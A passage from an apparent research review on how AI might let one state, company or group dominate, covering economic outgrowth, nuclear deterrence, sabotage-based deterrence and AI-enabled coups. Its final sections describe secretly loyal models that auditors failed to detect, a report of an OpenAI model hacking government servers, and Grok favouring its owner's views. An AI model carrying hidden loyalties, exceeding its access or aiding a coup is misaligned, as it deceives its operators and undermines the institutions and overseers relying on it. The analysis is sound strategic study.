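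In the simulations, slow investment delayed divergence but did not prevent it. Sytsma gave both blocs the same kind of capital market, though real ones may differ. *Global Reallocation of Capital in the Era of Geo-Economic Fragmentation* (2026) models international investment. In its model, political tension raises the cost of investing across borders and can widen the differences between countries in AI use and productivity. Some capital can still move between the two sides through countries that deal with both. Cutting a rival off from investment could therefore help the leader pull ahead, unless enough of the money reached the rival by other routes.

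A different simulation, *Modeling AI-Driven Production and Competitiveness* (2025), gave almost the opposite result. In it, the United States keeps a steady lead as long as AI assists human workers, but China can catch up once AI produces things independently, because its AI agents multiply and improve quickly. This result also depends on the simulation's assumptions, since a shortage of advanced chips could limit how many agents China can run. But it shows that the country with the best AI might not get the most output from it.

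### How differences in growth compound

Suppose the leader's economy grows by 150% a year and everyone else's grows by 100%. Each year, the leader's output is multiplied by 2.5 and the others' by 2, so the leader gains 25% relative to them (2.5 / 2 = 1.25). After ten years,

1.25^10 ≈ 9.3

The leader has become about nine times larger relative to everyone else. The followers are also about 1,000 times richer than when they started, so they may not feel that they are losing. After 20 years at these rates, the leader's relative gain is about 87-fold, close to Sytsma's threshold.

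Growth today is too slow for this to happen quickly. If one economy grows by 3% a year and another by 2%, the first gains only about 10% on the second in ten years. It would need around 230 years to gain as much as the leader in the example gains in ten.

The effect of a ninefold gain depends on the leader's starting share of world output. A country with a quarter of world output would have about three-quarters after ten years, and would pass half in about five. A company with a thousandth would still have less than 1% after ten years and would need 31 years to reach half. Wealth is therefore a much more realistic route to dominance for a large country than for a company, unless the company can grow far faster than the economy around it.

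### Could one country outgrow the rest?

Davidson discusses this possibility in Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025). The leader would not have to attack anyone or break international rules. Davidson deliberately leaves out military responses, including nuclear deterrence, which might protect a country no matter how much poorer it was than the leader.

His argument starts from the idea that growth will speed up, though he notes that most economists don't expect this. When AI and robots can do all work, an economy can turn output into more workers, which produce more output. In the simplest version of his model, an economy's growth rate is proportional to its size, so an economy twice as large as another grows at twice the rate and pulls further ahead.

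The same thing can happen when countries follow the same path at different times. If one economy is 50% larger than another and both grow at 3% a year, the larger one is about 14 years ahead. Suppose growth speeds up until output doubles every two years, while the lag stays at 14 years. The leader is then seven doublings ahead, or 128 times larger, and produces over 99% of their combined output.

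Trade makes this harder. If the United States, with about 25% of world output, stopped trading with everyone else, the others could form a bloc with 75% and outgrow it. A country or bloc therefore needs more than half of world output to outgrow the rest without trading with them. Davidson thinks the United States could pass that threshold by leading in AI. Britain's share of world output rose eightfold between 1500 and 1900, from 1% to 8%, and he calculates that a similar gain would give the United States about 72%. But Britain's rise took four centuries, and it is much easier to multiply a small share by eight than to take most of the world's output from several large economies at once.

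An alliance could start from a stronger position. By Davidson's figures, the United States, the European Union, Japan, Britain, Canada and Australia together produce about 50.5% of world output, a narrow majority that they would lose if any one of them dropped out.

No country makes everything it needs. The Dutch company ASML, for example, is the only maker of the machines that produce the most advanced chips. Davidson imagines a sudden end to trade that cuts every country's output to a third. A leader that produced more than half of the world's output would still do so, and it could recover quickly if output soon doubled every year. It could also reduce trade gradually, or threaten to stop trading to get better terms. He therefore thinks dependence on foreign suppliers would only delay the leader.

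If a bloc of 51 out of 100 equal partners can outgrow the other 49, then 26 of the 51 can later do the same to the remaining 25. Fear of this could deter the bloc from acting. Davidson thinks a shared ideology might overcome the fear, and a single country would have less to worry about, because its government could stop part of the economy from breaking away.

### Whether copying keeps followers in the race

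Davidson's strongest objection to his own argument is that technology spreads. No country has most of the world's workers, factories and raw materials, so American AI companies would earn the most by selling their systems to factories abroad. If a German company used American AI to build advanced robots, the robots would be in Germany, where local engineers could study them and the government could tax the profits. The next generation of robots would then also be spread across the world from the start.

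A government that wanted to outgrow the rest of the world would have to ban many of these profitable sales. Companies would lobby against the bans, and much of the public might object to impoverishing friendly democracies. Davidson therefore thinks one country could probably succeed only with a large, well-coordinated effort to stop its technology from spreading. A small group that had seized power might make that effort, but he thinks it more likely that the United States and its allies would do so against authoritarian countries, by extending their existing controls on chips.

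Kokotajlo disagreed in the LessWrong discussion of *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world*. As with leaks, he expected copying to speed up less than invention, so a copy would be obsolete before foreign engineers finished it. Davidson replied that followers would have AI too, so copying should speed up along with invention. They agreed that much depends on how good the followers' AI is. Davidson estimated that in an intelligence explosion like the one in AI 2027, a six-month lead would give the leader about a million times more effective compute. He accepted that followers that far behind might copy too slowly to keep up.

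Davidson and Kokotajlo differed more about what happens after the burst of software progress ends. Davidson expects followers to get roughly equal AI within months, which still leaves them time to compete if an advanced robot economy takes many years to build. Kokotajlo expects the industrial build-up to overlap with the software explosion and to be so fast that the leader already has more than half of the useful factories and machines by then.

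His first example of this had Israel getting six months ahead with 5% of the world's computing power, while the United States had more than ten times as much. He withdrew the example in the same comment because the United States would catch up quickly with so many more chips. This limits his claim, since a time lead gives less of an advantage when the follower has much more hardware.

Existing companies could also keep the leader from taking all the gains. ASML could refuse to share its knowledge unless it got a large part of the profits, or wait six months and deal with the follower. Kokotajlo suggested that a superintelligence could buy the company, hack it, bribe its staff or go straight to its suppliers. Davidson thought rebuilding ASML's factories would take many months, and pointed out that the company keeps some secrets on computers without an internet connection and in its employees'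 heads. A delay of several months could be enough to lose a six-month lead.

A country that got far ahead might not stay there, because others could catch up once it reached the limits of what technology can do. Davidson suggests that it could make its lead permanent by claiming resources in space. Less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches the Earth, so a country that took most of the rest would have vastly more energy than everyone else. It is unclear whether a country with 60% of world output could take much more than 60% of these resources. But one that already had 90% could keep its advantage even after everyone had the same technology.

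### Could one company do it?

Davidson thinks it is unlikely but surprisingly plausible that a company could outgrow the rest of the world economically. It would first need a monopoly on the best AI, which it might get by automating its research before anyone else and then buying most of the available chips. It would have fewer coordination problems than a country, because it could refuse any sale that helped its rivals catch up.

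The leading company would have difficulty acquiring enough physical capital, meaning factories, machines and buildings. The world has about $400 trillion of it. Suppose the company acquired $1 trillion and then had nine months before rivals matched its AI. If its capital doubled every month, it would end up with $512 trillion ($1 trillion × 2^9). If its capital doubled once a year, which is Davidson's estimate for the period just after AGI, the company would need almost nine years to match the rest of the world, even if everyone else's capital stopped growing.

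He later decided that he should have started his calculation at the end of the software explosion, when the company would have much better AI to design its robots. In the scenario he then found most plausible, the company has a six-month lead and about $250 billion of capital, which doubles in about a month at first and faster later. To pass $400 trillion in six months, that capital would have to double every 17 days on average, and he would still bet against that.

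The company would also need its government not to intervene. During those months, the company would be gaining the industrial capacity to produce weapons on a huge scale, and the government could seize its factories before there were too many to control.

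## Deterrence: how weaker states could keep a leader from dominating

A company that started making weapons on a huge scale would have to worry about its own government, while a government that did so would only have to worry about other governments. In Situational Awareness, Leopold Aschenbrenner argues that superintelligence would give its owner military supremacy even over countries with nuclear weapons. Better sensors would find their submarines and mobile missile launchers, swarms of tiny drones would sabotage their forces, and robot factories could build thousands of interceptors for every enemy missile. He expects that a leader ahead by a couple of years could crush a rival's military with few losses of its own.

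*The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) describes a "dominance doctrine". Its supporters expect AI to speed up both AI research and weapons research, increasing the leader's advantage until it can easily disarm everyone else. They think the leader could then shut down every other AI programme and make its position permanent.

### One step ahead or fifteen

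The leader's closest rival would probably have AI nearly as good as the leader's, whereas Aschenbrenner mostly compares superintelligence with armies that have nothing like it. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) imagine AI improving through numbered capability levels, starting at level 1 today. They think the gap between two rivals may matter more than whether the leader has reached a particular level. AI at level 30 might be decisive against a rival at level 15 but not against one at level 29. People who want their country to win the race seem to assume instead that at some level N, AI becomes decisive against everyone with weaker AI, including a rival at level N − 1.

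The number of levels between the leader and a follower depends on how fast the leader climbs. If each level takes two months, a follower who is four months behind is two levels behind. A four-month lead would equal 15 levels only if the leader climbed a level about every eight days.

The argument fails if a single step in capability crosses a decisive threshold. An AI that can find nine in ten of a rival's submarines doesn't make an attack safe, but a slightly better one that finds them all might. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) likewise argues that superintelligence would be decisive only if it brought a sudden leap in military power, as nuclear weapons did, and could also overcome nuclear deterrence. The argument also fails if research speeds up so much that a rival only a short time behind is many levels behind in capability. And a leader only one step ahead could use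 that advantage to wreck its rival's AI project before the rival reaches the next level.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that a country going through an intelligence explosion would be more likely to lose control of its AI, and then no country would hold the advantage. This is a good reason for a country not to race, but it doesn't rule out dominance, because the AI systems themselves could end up with the advantage.

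Even if the argument holds, it protects only countries close behind the leader. A country at level 10 would be almost as vulnerable to the country at level 29 as to the one at level 30. Most countries are that far behind, and need a defence that works without good AI.

### What a disarming strike needs

Nuclear weapons are the obvious way for a weaker state to deter a stronger one. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace said on the 80,000 Hours podcast that disputes between nuclear powers depend less on strength than on a "balance of nerves". He pointed out that the American economy is about 15 times the size of Russia's, and that the United States and South Korea together have about 1,000 times the economic weight of North Korea. Yet they have little power to make either Russia or North Korea give way on anything that country considers vital.

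Deterrence works only if enough of a state's weapons survive a first attack for it to retaliate. An attacker could try to prevent retaliation by destroying all the weapons before launch (which strategists call a "splendid first strike"), cutting the links between leaders and their forces, or shooting down whatever the victim fires.

Such a strike is so difficult because each additional hidden launcher lowers the chance of destroying them all. If an attacker has an independent chance p of destroying each of n launchers, its chance of destroying all of them is p^n.

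| Chance of destroying each launcher | All of 10 launchers | All of 50 | All of 200 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 95% | 60% | 8% | almost 0 |
| 99% | 90% | 61% | 13% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 95% | 82% |

The results would not be independent, because one breakthrough in tracking could expose every submarine and one good decoy technique could hide them all. The chance of complete success is therefore higher than the table shows, but the attacker would depend entirely on a single method.

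Winter-Levy expects submarines to remain the hardest targets. The oceans are vast and noisy, and seawater blocks most of the signals that reveal ships and aircraft. AI could combine many faint signals from different sensors, but the defender could respond with decoys, jamming and quieter boats. A single submarine may carry as many as 200 warheads, so an attacker would need to destroy them all. He cites the researcher Tom Stefanick, who expects missile submarines to remain reliable for at least another 20 years.

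AI might help more against mobile launchers, the large trucks that carry nuclear missiles around Russia and China. The United States already collects more images and signals than its analysts can study, and AI could use them to greatly narrow the search. Lalwani thinks the defender still has cheap ways to respond, such as covering roads with netting, building dummy launchers and moving under cloud. None of these requires AI as good as the attacker's, so a country far behind in AI could still use them.

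Lalwani and Winter-Levy are also sceptical about missile defence. An attacker can launch from unexpected directions and add decoys that cost less than the interceptors needed to stop them. Winter-Levy says the United States is talking about spending around $3.5 trillion over 20 years on a system that might stop North Korea's missiles, but not an arsenal the size of Russia's. Even perfect missile defence would not stop nuclear weapons delivered by other means.

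They are least sure about command networks. Some command bunkers lie about 700 metres underground, where even a direct nuclear hit might not destroy them, but the networks that carry warnings and orders probably contain flaws that AI could find. Winter-Levy calls cyberattack the most plausible way for AI to weaken deterrence, though he thinks it would mainly give the attacker time to find the hidden weapons. Cutting a government off from its forces might not prevent retaliation. British submarines carry a letter in which the prime minister may have ordered the commander to fire if Britain has been destroyed, and during the Cold War the Soviet Union built a system to retaliate automatically if its leaders were dead.

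An attacker would have to do all of this at nearly the same moment, and could not rehearse it on the real target, because a realistic test against a rival's submarines or command network would look like the start of a war. The attacker would have to rely on simulations of systems that the defender keeps as secret as possible. Lalwani asked what a president would do if an AI system claimed to know, with complete certainty, where all of China's nuclear weapons were. The president might not believe the claim, and even if he did, he might not risk his country by acting on it.

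### How many losses would an attacker accept?

The case for deterrence is weaker if the attacker doesn't need complete success. Winter-Levy said nuclear strategists disagree about whether it does. Most academics think that destroying 90% of a large arsenal is pointless, because the remaining 10% would still devastate the attacker. But American policy has long been based on damage limitation, the view that losing two cities is very different from losing 20. Rodriguez, who interviewed him, found the case for damage limitation fairly persuasive.

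The odds are much better for an attacker who can tolerate a few surviving launchers. With 200 launchers and a 99% chance of destroying each, the attacker has only a 13% chance of destroying them all, but a 98% chance of leaving no more than five. If each survivor carries one warhead, and missile defence can stop a handful, a ruthless leader might accept the risk. If one of the survivors is a submarine carrying many warheads, five is far too many. Deterrence therefore depends partly on what kind of weapons survive and partly on how ruthless the leader is.

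*An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (Pimpale, 2026) makes the main opposing case. Pimpale thinks a disarming strike has been too expensive rather than physically impossible, and that AI could make it affordable by the mid-2030s. In his example, a missile costs $1 million and the interceptor that stops it costs $10 million, so the side building missiles wins any spending contest. If AI cut the interceptor's price to $100,000 and the missile's price stayed the same, the side building interceptors would win.

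Pimpale expects AI to cut the cost of military hardware about tenfold, but his calculation assumes an interceptor that gets 100 times cheaper. A tenfold cut would bring the interceptor down to $1 million, the same as the missile, and the defender could still add cheap decoys. Even a tenfold cut is hard to reach by automating office work. Pimpale uses the accounts of two rocket companies, where making and launching the products takes 31 to 51% of spending and research and administration take most of the rest. If AI made all the research and administration free, total costs would fall only two- or threefold. To reach tenfold, production costs would also have to fall by a factor of three to five. Pimpale thinks this is possible because components could get much cheaper and military products have more paperwork to cut, but it is a big assumption for an argument that is meant to work without better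 robots.

Pimpale also assumes that the follower's costs stay the same, but a follower slightly behind in AI would get cheaper weapons too. If the leader's costs fell tenfold and the follower's fivefold, an interceptor would cost $1 million and a missile $200,000, so missiles would still be the better buy. His argument is strongest for the case of a nuclear power far behind in AI, as Russia might be.

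Such a country could build more weapons, which works until each new one costs more to build than it costs the leader to counter. It could try to negotiate limits on satellites and interceptors, but Pimpale sees little reason for the leader to agree. If it acts early enough, it could also attack the leader's AI advantage directly.

Pimpale also thinks moral restraint could weaken. More accurate missiles would allow smaller warheads, so he suggests a disarming strike might kill tens of thousands of people rather than the tens of millions Cold War planners expected. That would remove part of what held American leaders back when only they had the bomb.

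### Windows of vulnerability

Lalwani and Winter-Levy concede that a very fast takeoff could change their conclusions. Winter-Levy thinks the outcome depends on whether the leader turns better AI into a military advantage faster than other states adapt. If the leader does, its rivals face a window of vulnerability. There is a mild precedent from the 1960s to the 1980s, when the American navy was at times surprisingly good at tracking Soviet submarines, though never good enough for a disarming strike. It succeeded partly because the Soviets were slow to make their submarines quieter.

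How much warning other states get depends on the kind of advantage the leader gains. Filling the oceans with sensors or building a huge missile shield would take years, and everyone would notice. But if an AI system suddenly got much better at interpreting data the United States already collects, other states might not know that their launchers were no longer hidden. Winter-Levy expects governments to act slowly even then, because they would have to test the system, change their plans and convince their leaders. This is reassuring about elected governments with functioning bureaucracies, but a small group that trusted its AI and answered to nobody could move faster.

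Nuclear states are already adapting, though mostly for reasons other than AI. *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026), from Perry World House, a research centre at the University of Pennsylvania, describes these changes. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic weapons, expired in February 2026 with no replacement. China is expanding its forces and tested a missile over the Pacific in July. France plans to enlarge its arsenal, and the United States is working on a missile shield called Golden Dome.

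Larger arsenals make a disarming strike harder, so the arms race helps prevent dominance, but it also makes accidental war more likely. A government that fears losing contact with its forces may let lower-ranking officers launch weapons, and one that fears a surprise attack may decide to fire at the first warning. Pimpale expects governments to make some of these changes as soon as they believe AI might make a disarming strike possible, even if it doesn't.

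### A standoff built on sabotage

A state that doubts its weapons will survive has a reason to stop the leader earlier. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) proposes a form of deterrence based on this incentive, called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). Any state that made an aggressive bid for dominance through AI would expect its rivals to sabotage the project before it succeeded.

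As a path through takeoff, it would go roughly like this.

1. The United States, China and other capable states watch one another's laboratories and data centres.
2. They make clear what they won't tolerate, above all AI systems that develop their successors without human involvement. If a rival gets close, they threaten to disrupt its project, starting with covert sabotage and going on, if necessary, to open cyberattacks and finally physical attacks on data centres.
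3. The rival expects to lose its project and stops short of the line.
4. Everyone keeps improving and using AI below the line, while governments negotiate something more durable.

The last step would do the most to prevent dominance. If the leader stops at the line, a follower seven months behind can reach it in about seven months, so a standoff that lasts longer than that removes the lead. But each of the earlier steps has to work for long enough.

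### Would states see a project in time?

Jason Ross Arnold argues in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025) that chips and data centres are a poor guide to how close a country is to superintelligence. A new algorithm might matter as much and is far easier to hide. Senior American officials said they were surprised when DeepSeek released R1. American agencies would have to watch many laboratories, each with several sites, and China's closed political system makes it especially hard to spy on.

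A false alarm or a missed project could be disastrous. If China bought a large number of chips for ordinary cloud services, the United States might mistake them for a superintelligence project and attack. If the United States missed a real project, it might find out too late to stop it. Arnold fears that each side would feel pressure to strike first because it expected the other to strike.

Hendrycks and Adam Khoja, his colleague at the Center for AI Safety, reply in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (2025) that poor visibility makes any race to superintelligence dangerous, with or without their proposal. That is fair, and it answers the charge that the proposal creates the problem, but it doesn't show that states could see rivals' AI projects well enough to make deterrence work.

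The evidence from 2026 is discouraging for deterrence. METR's staff worked inside Anthropic with the company's cooperation and still could not determine how much faster it was improving its models. A foreign intelligence agency would have to make the same judgement without that cooperation. The proposed line is also unclear, because Claude leads a growing share of Anthropic's research and there is no obvious moment at which a rival should act.

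An agency that can spy closely on a project can probably also steal from it. Arnold counts such theft as a danger, because each side could use what it learned to move faster, but it would also shorten the leader's lead.

### Would the threat be credible?

Hendrycks and Khoja think rivals could disrupt AI projects today. The largest data centres are too big and too hot to hide underground easily, security at most laboratories is lax, and the supply of advanced chips depends on a few fragile links. Protecting all of this would take time and money that a developer would rather spend on research.

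Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubt that covert sabotage will remain a effective deterrent. Even in wars between countries with strong cyber forces, few cyberattacks have severely damaged a chosen target. A government project could also be much more secure than today's companies, with many AI systems fixing flaws. If covert sabotage stopped working, rivals could threaten only missile strikes, and a threat to bomb a nuclear power's data centres is either hard to believe or terrifying.

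Hendrycks and Khoja compare their proposal to American efforts against Iran's nuclear programme, but later events have made that comparison less favourable to the proposal. According to Perry World House, American and Israeli efforts to destroy Iran's nuclear facilities and make it bargain away the programme had still not succeeded in 2026. Iran also has no nuclear weapons to retaliate with, unlike the United States and China.

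A threat can also be credible and still fail to deter. The RAND researcher Iskander Rehman and his colleagues point out that a country that halts its own project loses about as much as one whose project is sabotaged. Suppose winning the race is worth W, sabotage succeeds with probability p, and a sabotaged country suffers an extra loss C compared with one that stopped voluntarily. Racing is worthwhile if

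(1 − p) × W > p × C

Suppose a country gains W if it wins the race and suffers an extra loss, C, if its project is sabotaged. If C is zero, the country gains by racing whenever sabotage has any chance of failing. If sabotage works nine times out of ten, C has to be more than a ninth of W to deter the country. That is a large loss, because W could be control of the world. C could include the money spent on the project, a trade embargo or the risk of war.

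Hendrycks and Khoja accept that some countries might race anyway. They argue that the threat of sabotage would still force a racing country to spend heavily on protection, and that its refusal to negotiate would reveal its intentions. The proposal then depends on sabotage working, more than once if necessary.

### Would states hold back?

Restraint requires governments to believe that superintelligence could be decisive or catastrophic, and to know that their rivals believe this too. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that the standoff works only if leaders already believe in it. Some critics, including Wildeford and Oscar Delaney in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, doubt that governments would have enough foresight. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that intelligence agencies and cyber commands routinely spy on rivals and prepare to disrupt their technology.

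Researchers also disagree about how precise the line should be. David Abecassis argues that fully automated research could lead to superintelligence within days or weeks, too soon for anyone to respond. Hendrycks and Khoja think it would take months to years, and that states could agree on an earlier line if necessary. They add that vague threats can deter. The United States has never said exactly how destructive a cyberattack would have to be to bring a nuclear response, yet nobody has taken down its power grid. But a rival can avoid that response by doing nothing, while an AI developer under commercial pressure is always moving towards the line and needs to know roughly where it is.

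AI systems could also cause incidents that nobody ordered. *US v China* (2026), an opinion article by Cory Alpert in The Straits Times, notes that during Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington in September, news broke that an OpenAI model had hacked into government servers in Australia, an American ally. If an American company's model broke into a Chinese military network, Beijing would have to guess whether Washington was behind it, possibly while already worried about sabotage.

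According to Katzke and Futerman, a state might race without provoking an attack if its rivals thought they could still win the race. A close race may therefore be less likely to lead to preventive war than a lopsided one, at least until one side starts to pull away.

### How long could a standoff last?

The standoff gets weaker as AI improves, even if nobody crosses the line. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that algorithms and chips will keep improving, and that developers may learn to spread training across many small sites. Eventually, developers would no longer need an enormous data centre to surpass today's best AI.

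The growth rates that Genewein and colleagues use suggest roughly how quickly this could happen. If algorithms become three times as efficient each year, a forbidden system that needs 100,000 chips today will need about 3,700 in three years. If they become six times as efficient each year, it will need fewer than 500. Better chips would lower both numbers. Rivals that could easily see and threaten a data centre with 100,000 chips might never find one with a few hundred.

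Hendrycks and Khoja hope the standoff will hold for some years, until states can inspect one another's projects and enforce an agreement, so it would mainly give them time to work out a treaty. If states use the time only to prepare for a breakout, the standoff could end with several countries close to superintelligence and all of them hiding it.

### Followers acting together

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum write that if AI gives the winner no decisive advantage, the winner cannot dominate the other nations, at least if they act together. This is almost true by definition, so the practical question is whether they would act together while they still could.

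Weaker states would be closer to the leader if they pooled their computing power. Colin Kahl, a former Pentagon official, reports in *The Myth of the AI Race* (2026) that American companies control roughly 70% of the world's AI computing power and Chinese companies around 10%. With equally good algorithms, and effective compute growing tenfold a year, China would be about ten months behind. If everyone outside the United States pooled their chips, they would have roughly 30% and be a little over four months behind.

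Such a pool is unlikely because it would have to include many American allies, and its members would have to trust one another with their best AI. The leader could also split a coalition by offering its members a good deal. Aschenbrenner wants the United States to make a similar offer once its victory is clear, promising China and others non-interference and a share of the benefits in return for limits on dangerous technology. A follower that expected such an offer might wait for it rather than risk a confrontation.

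Coalitions need less trust if their members share only protection. France's plan for a larger arsenal includes a policy of "forward deterrence", meant to strengthen the security of other European states. Countries that supply essential parts of the chip industry could threaten to cut off a leader without sharing any AI, but this threat works only while the leader still needs those parts.

### Two unequal powers

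Kahl forecasts an "asymmetric form of AI bipolarity" in which neither the United States nor China wins outright. The United States would lead in the most advanced models and in computing power, while China would lead in spreading cheaper models around the world and putting AI into factories, machines and infrastructure. He thinks this became more likely in December 2025, when the Trump administration decided to let approved Chinese customers buy Nvidia's H200, its second most powerful chip.

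An uneven balance like this could prevent dominance because military power takes more than good AI models. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cite Jeffrey Ding and Allan Dafoe, who argue, based on earlier technologies, that AI is unlikely to lead to military dominance quickly. If military strength depends mainly on how many drones and other weapons a country has, the country with better factories could make up for slightly worse AI.

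However, Kahl's forecast assumes that a lead in one area doesn't soon produce a lead in the others. That fits the present, but it would stop being true if American AI could design and run factories that outproduced China's. He published in January, before METR's assessment of Anthropic, and the faster progress there may make the American lead in models matter more than it did then. Even if neither country ruled the whole world, two unequal powers could also dominate everyone else between them, including non-nuclear countries that depended on one of them for AI and protection.

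### What deterrence depends on

Nuclear deterrence can work even if nobody can see inside the leader's laboratories, as long as enough weapons would survive whatever the leader develops. A state with good submarines and many decoys can still deter a rival whose AI takes it by surprise, but a state whose weapons might not survive has to notice the project early and be able to stop it. Better-protected nuclear forces would therefore make the sabotage standoff less dangerous, because governments could wait for clearer evidence before attacking a data centre.

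Deterrence depends on rivals being able to see a project and credibly threaten it, but a developer that improves its security against theft also makes its work harder to observe and sabotage. Hendrycks and Khoja recommend that states avoid hardening their projects in ways that rivals would see as a bid for dominance. But if a government left its best AI easy to sabotage, terrorists and criminals could steal it more easily too. Inspections could reduce this conflict by letting rivals see what a project is doing without giving them its secrets.

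A follower has enough warning only if it can notice, decide and act between the first clear sign of danger and the moment the leader becomes able to disarm it. Suppose it needs three months to be sure what a rival is doing, one month to decide and two months to respond. Those six months would be easily fast enough if the leader had to build a missile shield, but far too slow if automated research could expose every launcher in three months. A state can disperse its launchers in days and build decoys in months, but new submarines take years, so it has to order them long before it knows whether it will need them.

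Survivable forces also leave much of a country's way of life unprotected. A leader that could not invade China or Russia might still outgrow them economically, control space, or dominate countries that nobody would fight a nuclear war to defend. Hendrycks and colleagues distinguish dominance below the nuclear level from a full strategic monopoly, and deterrence is much better at preventing the monopoly. It offers no protection against a group that takes over its own government, because that group would then control the retaliatory weapons.

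## How one group could take control without being far ahead

To seize its own government, a group would not need better AI than foreign rivals or other developers have. It would have to overcome soldiers, officials, judges and voters, and competition between developers does nothing to keep those people as powerful as the developers.

Sotala argues in *Decisive Strategic Advantage without a Hard Takeoff (part 1)* that an AI could dominate without ever becoming vastly better than people at everything, but only if its ability in some form of attack exceeded the world's ability to defend against that attack. If attacking is easier than defending, a small edge in one crucial skill may be enough. The AI also has to survive afterwards, so if it runs on electricity from human-run power stations, it would endanger itself by destroying the society that runs them. One of Sotala's readers pointed out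 that this protection weakens as infrastructure becomes more automated.

Sotala (2018), in *Some conceptual highlights from “Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk”*, adds a lower threshold, which he calls a major strategic advantage. An actor has one if it could cause a global catastrophe (ten million deaths or more), whether or not it could rule afterwards. Close competition might keep every actor below the threshold for domination but leave several above this lower one.

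### Capturing a government from within

Kokotajlo argues in his *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* that small entities often gain control of large ones. He imagined a company taking over the American government through lobbying and activism that technology made more effective, with "maybe some skullduggery".

Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) analyses how such a capture could happen. There were more than 200 successful coups between 1950 and 2010. Some needed only a few battalions, because the plotters could keep the rest of the army from intervening. But they all needed people willing to take part. Mature democracies rarely have coups because soldiers stay loyal to democratic institutions and expect other soldiers to do the same, but AI could remove the need for willing participants.

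1. An army or government replaces many of its staff with AI systems. Competition pushes it to do so, and a war or other emergency may cut the safety checks short.
2. The systems end up loyal to one person. This can happen openly. A head of state who is also commander-in-chief can ask for military AI that follows both his orders and the law, and nobody may settle which comes first.
3. That person gives an order that human staff would have refused.
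4. AI systems do the work of anyone who strikes or resigns. Eventually they can replace the new ruler's own supporters too.

Replacing people with AI matters so much because each person can separately refuse to take part. Suppose a plot needs 20 commanders, each with an 80% chance of obeying an illegal order. If they decide independently, the chance that all 20 obey is about 1% (0.8^20). If 20 copies of one AI model hold those posts and all behave alike, the chance is 80%. Real officers influence one another, so 1% is too low, but the difference is still large. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) notes that systems built on humans are less prone to correlated failures. AI's uniformity could also help prevent a takeover, since if the model reliably refused illegal orders, no copy would obey the plotter.

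A head of state could also take power without robot soldiers. Governments often have legal powers that they lack the staff to use fully. With cheap AI labour, a leader could watch far more people and enforce laws selectively against opponents. He could also use AI to plan campaigns and find legal loopholes, and remove the checks on his power one at a time.

Forethought thinks the danger is much greater if one project is far ahead, but still serious if several are about level. The important gap is between the AI available to the plotters and the AI available to anyone who might stop them. Suppose three companies are level, each keeps its newest model to itself for four months, and capability doubles every month and a half. Each company would then have AI about six times as capable as anything the legislature can use. The gap could be just as large within a company if executives demanded unrestricted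 access to models they kept from most of their staff.

Someone who took over one country in a coup would not control the world, because other nuclear powers could still retaliate and foreign developers would still be close behind. Forethought worries that AI might give the leading country extreme dominance, which the coup's leader would then control. A coup would also take power away from the officials and voters who might have stopped that country from using its advantage.

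#### Divided authority and wide access

Forethought recommends dividing authority over military AI so that no one controls enough of it to stage a coup. Lower-ranking officers could each command a small group of autonomous weapons, or large operations could need approval from several senior officials, with a court able to veto unlawful orders. The AI systems should also refuse to break the law.

Extra approvals take time, which is a disadvantage in a war. Rules are also hard to write for a constitutional crisis, when authorities disagree about what is legal. An AI system that follows the intent of whoever wrote its rules gives that person enormous power, while one that defers to a committee could let the committee stage a coup. Forethought has no complete solution, but suggests testing the rules and the models on as many strange cases as possible.

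Contracts are another way to divide authority. Forethought hoped that AI companies' terms of service would restrain governments, because a government can't change those terms alone. In 2026 the Pentagon got around one company's terms by changing suppliers. It insisted on using Anthropic's models for "all lawful purposes", but Anthropic refused to loosen its restrictions on mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. In February the administration designated the company a supply chain risk and barred it from federal contracts. An appeals court upheld the blacklisting in September (Reuters, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic*, 2026). Meanwhile, other companies agreed to terms that appear to give the military more control (Toh and Mullins, *The Pentagon Has a Big Tech Problem*, 2026).

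Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, objected to letting one private company set military policy. His objection is reasonable, because nobody elected the company. But a promise to use AI only lawfully is weak protection against a leader who can decide what counts as lawful.

Wide access to AI capabilities would narrow the gap between plotters and everyone else. Forethought proposes making most strategic and political capabilities public, and sharing the more dangerous ones with auditors, employees and legislators from all major parties. Terrorists or foreign states might also get these capabilities, but Forethought argues that giving several groups access instead of one provides much of the protection and doesn't require a public release. Anthropic did something similar when it gave partner organisations early access to Mythos Preview, although it chose the partners itself.

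### One supplier inside many institutions

A developer whose AI runs in many governments, armies and companies could influence all of them at once. Its AI would only have to be good enough for them to buy. The worst case is that the AI is secretly loyal. *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* defines a secretly loyal model as one that advances a specific actor's interests without disclosing this to operators, auditors or users. That actor could be a company executive, a foreign state or anyone else able to interfere with the model's training.

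Forethought considers executives the greatest risk. Once AI does most of a company's research, an executive could have it build a secret loyalty into the next model without any other human knowing. That model could pass the loyalty on to its successors, and customers would eventually install these models in important institutions. The models might show no sign of the loyalty for years, then act on it in every institution at once, for example by falsely telling officers in different units that a coup had already succeeded.

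Researchers have built only simple versions of secretly loyal models. According to *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties*, Lamerton and Roger gave open-weight models narrow loyalties that showed only under specific conditions. Auditors with realistic resources, who could question the models but not look inside them, failed to tell them apart from normal ones. Asking the models directly never revealed the loyalty, even when the auditors knew its general form. It is unclear whether current methods can produce a model that uses its own judgement to find ways of helping whoever it is loyal to, which a coup would probably require.

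A milder case appeared in a product in July 2025, when users found that xAI's Grok 4 sometimes looked up Elon Musk's views before answering politically sensitive questions. xAI said this was unintended and resulted from the model having information about who made it. If so, a model can favour its developer's owner even if nobody designed it to.

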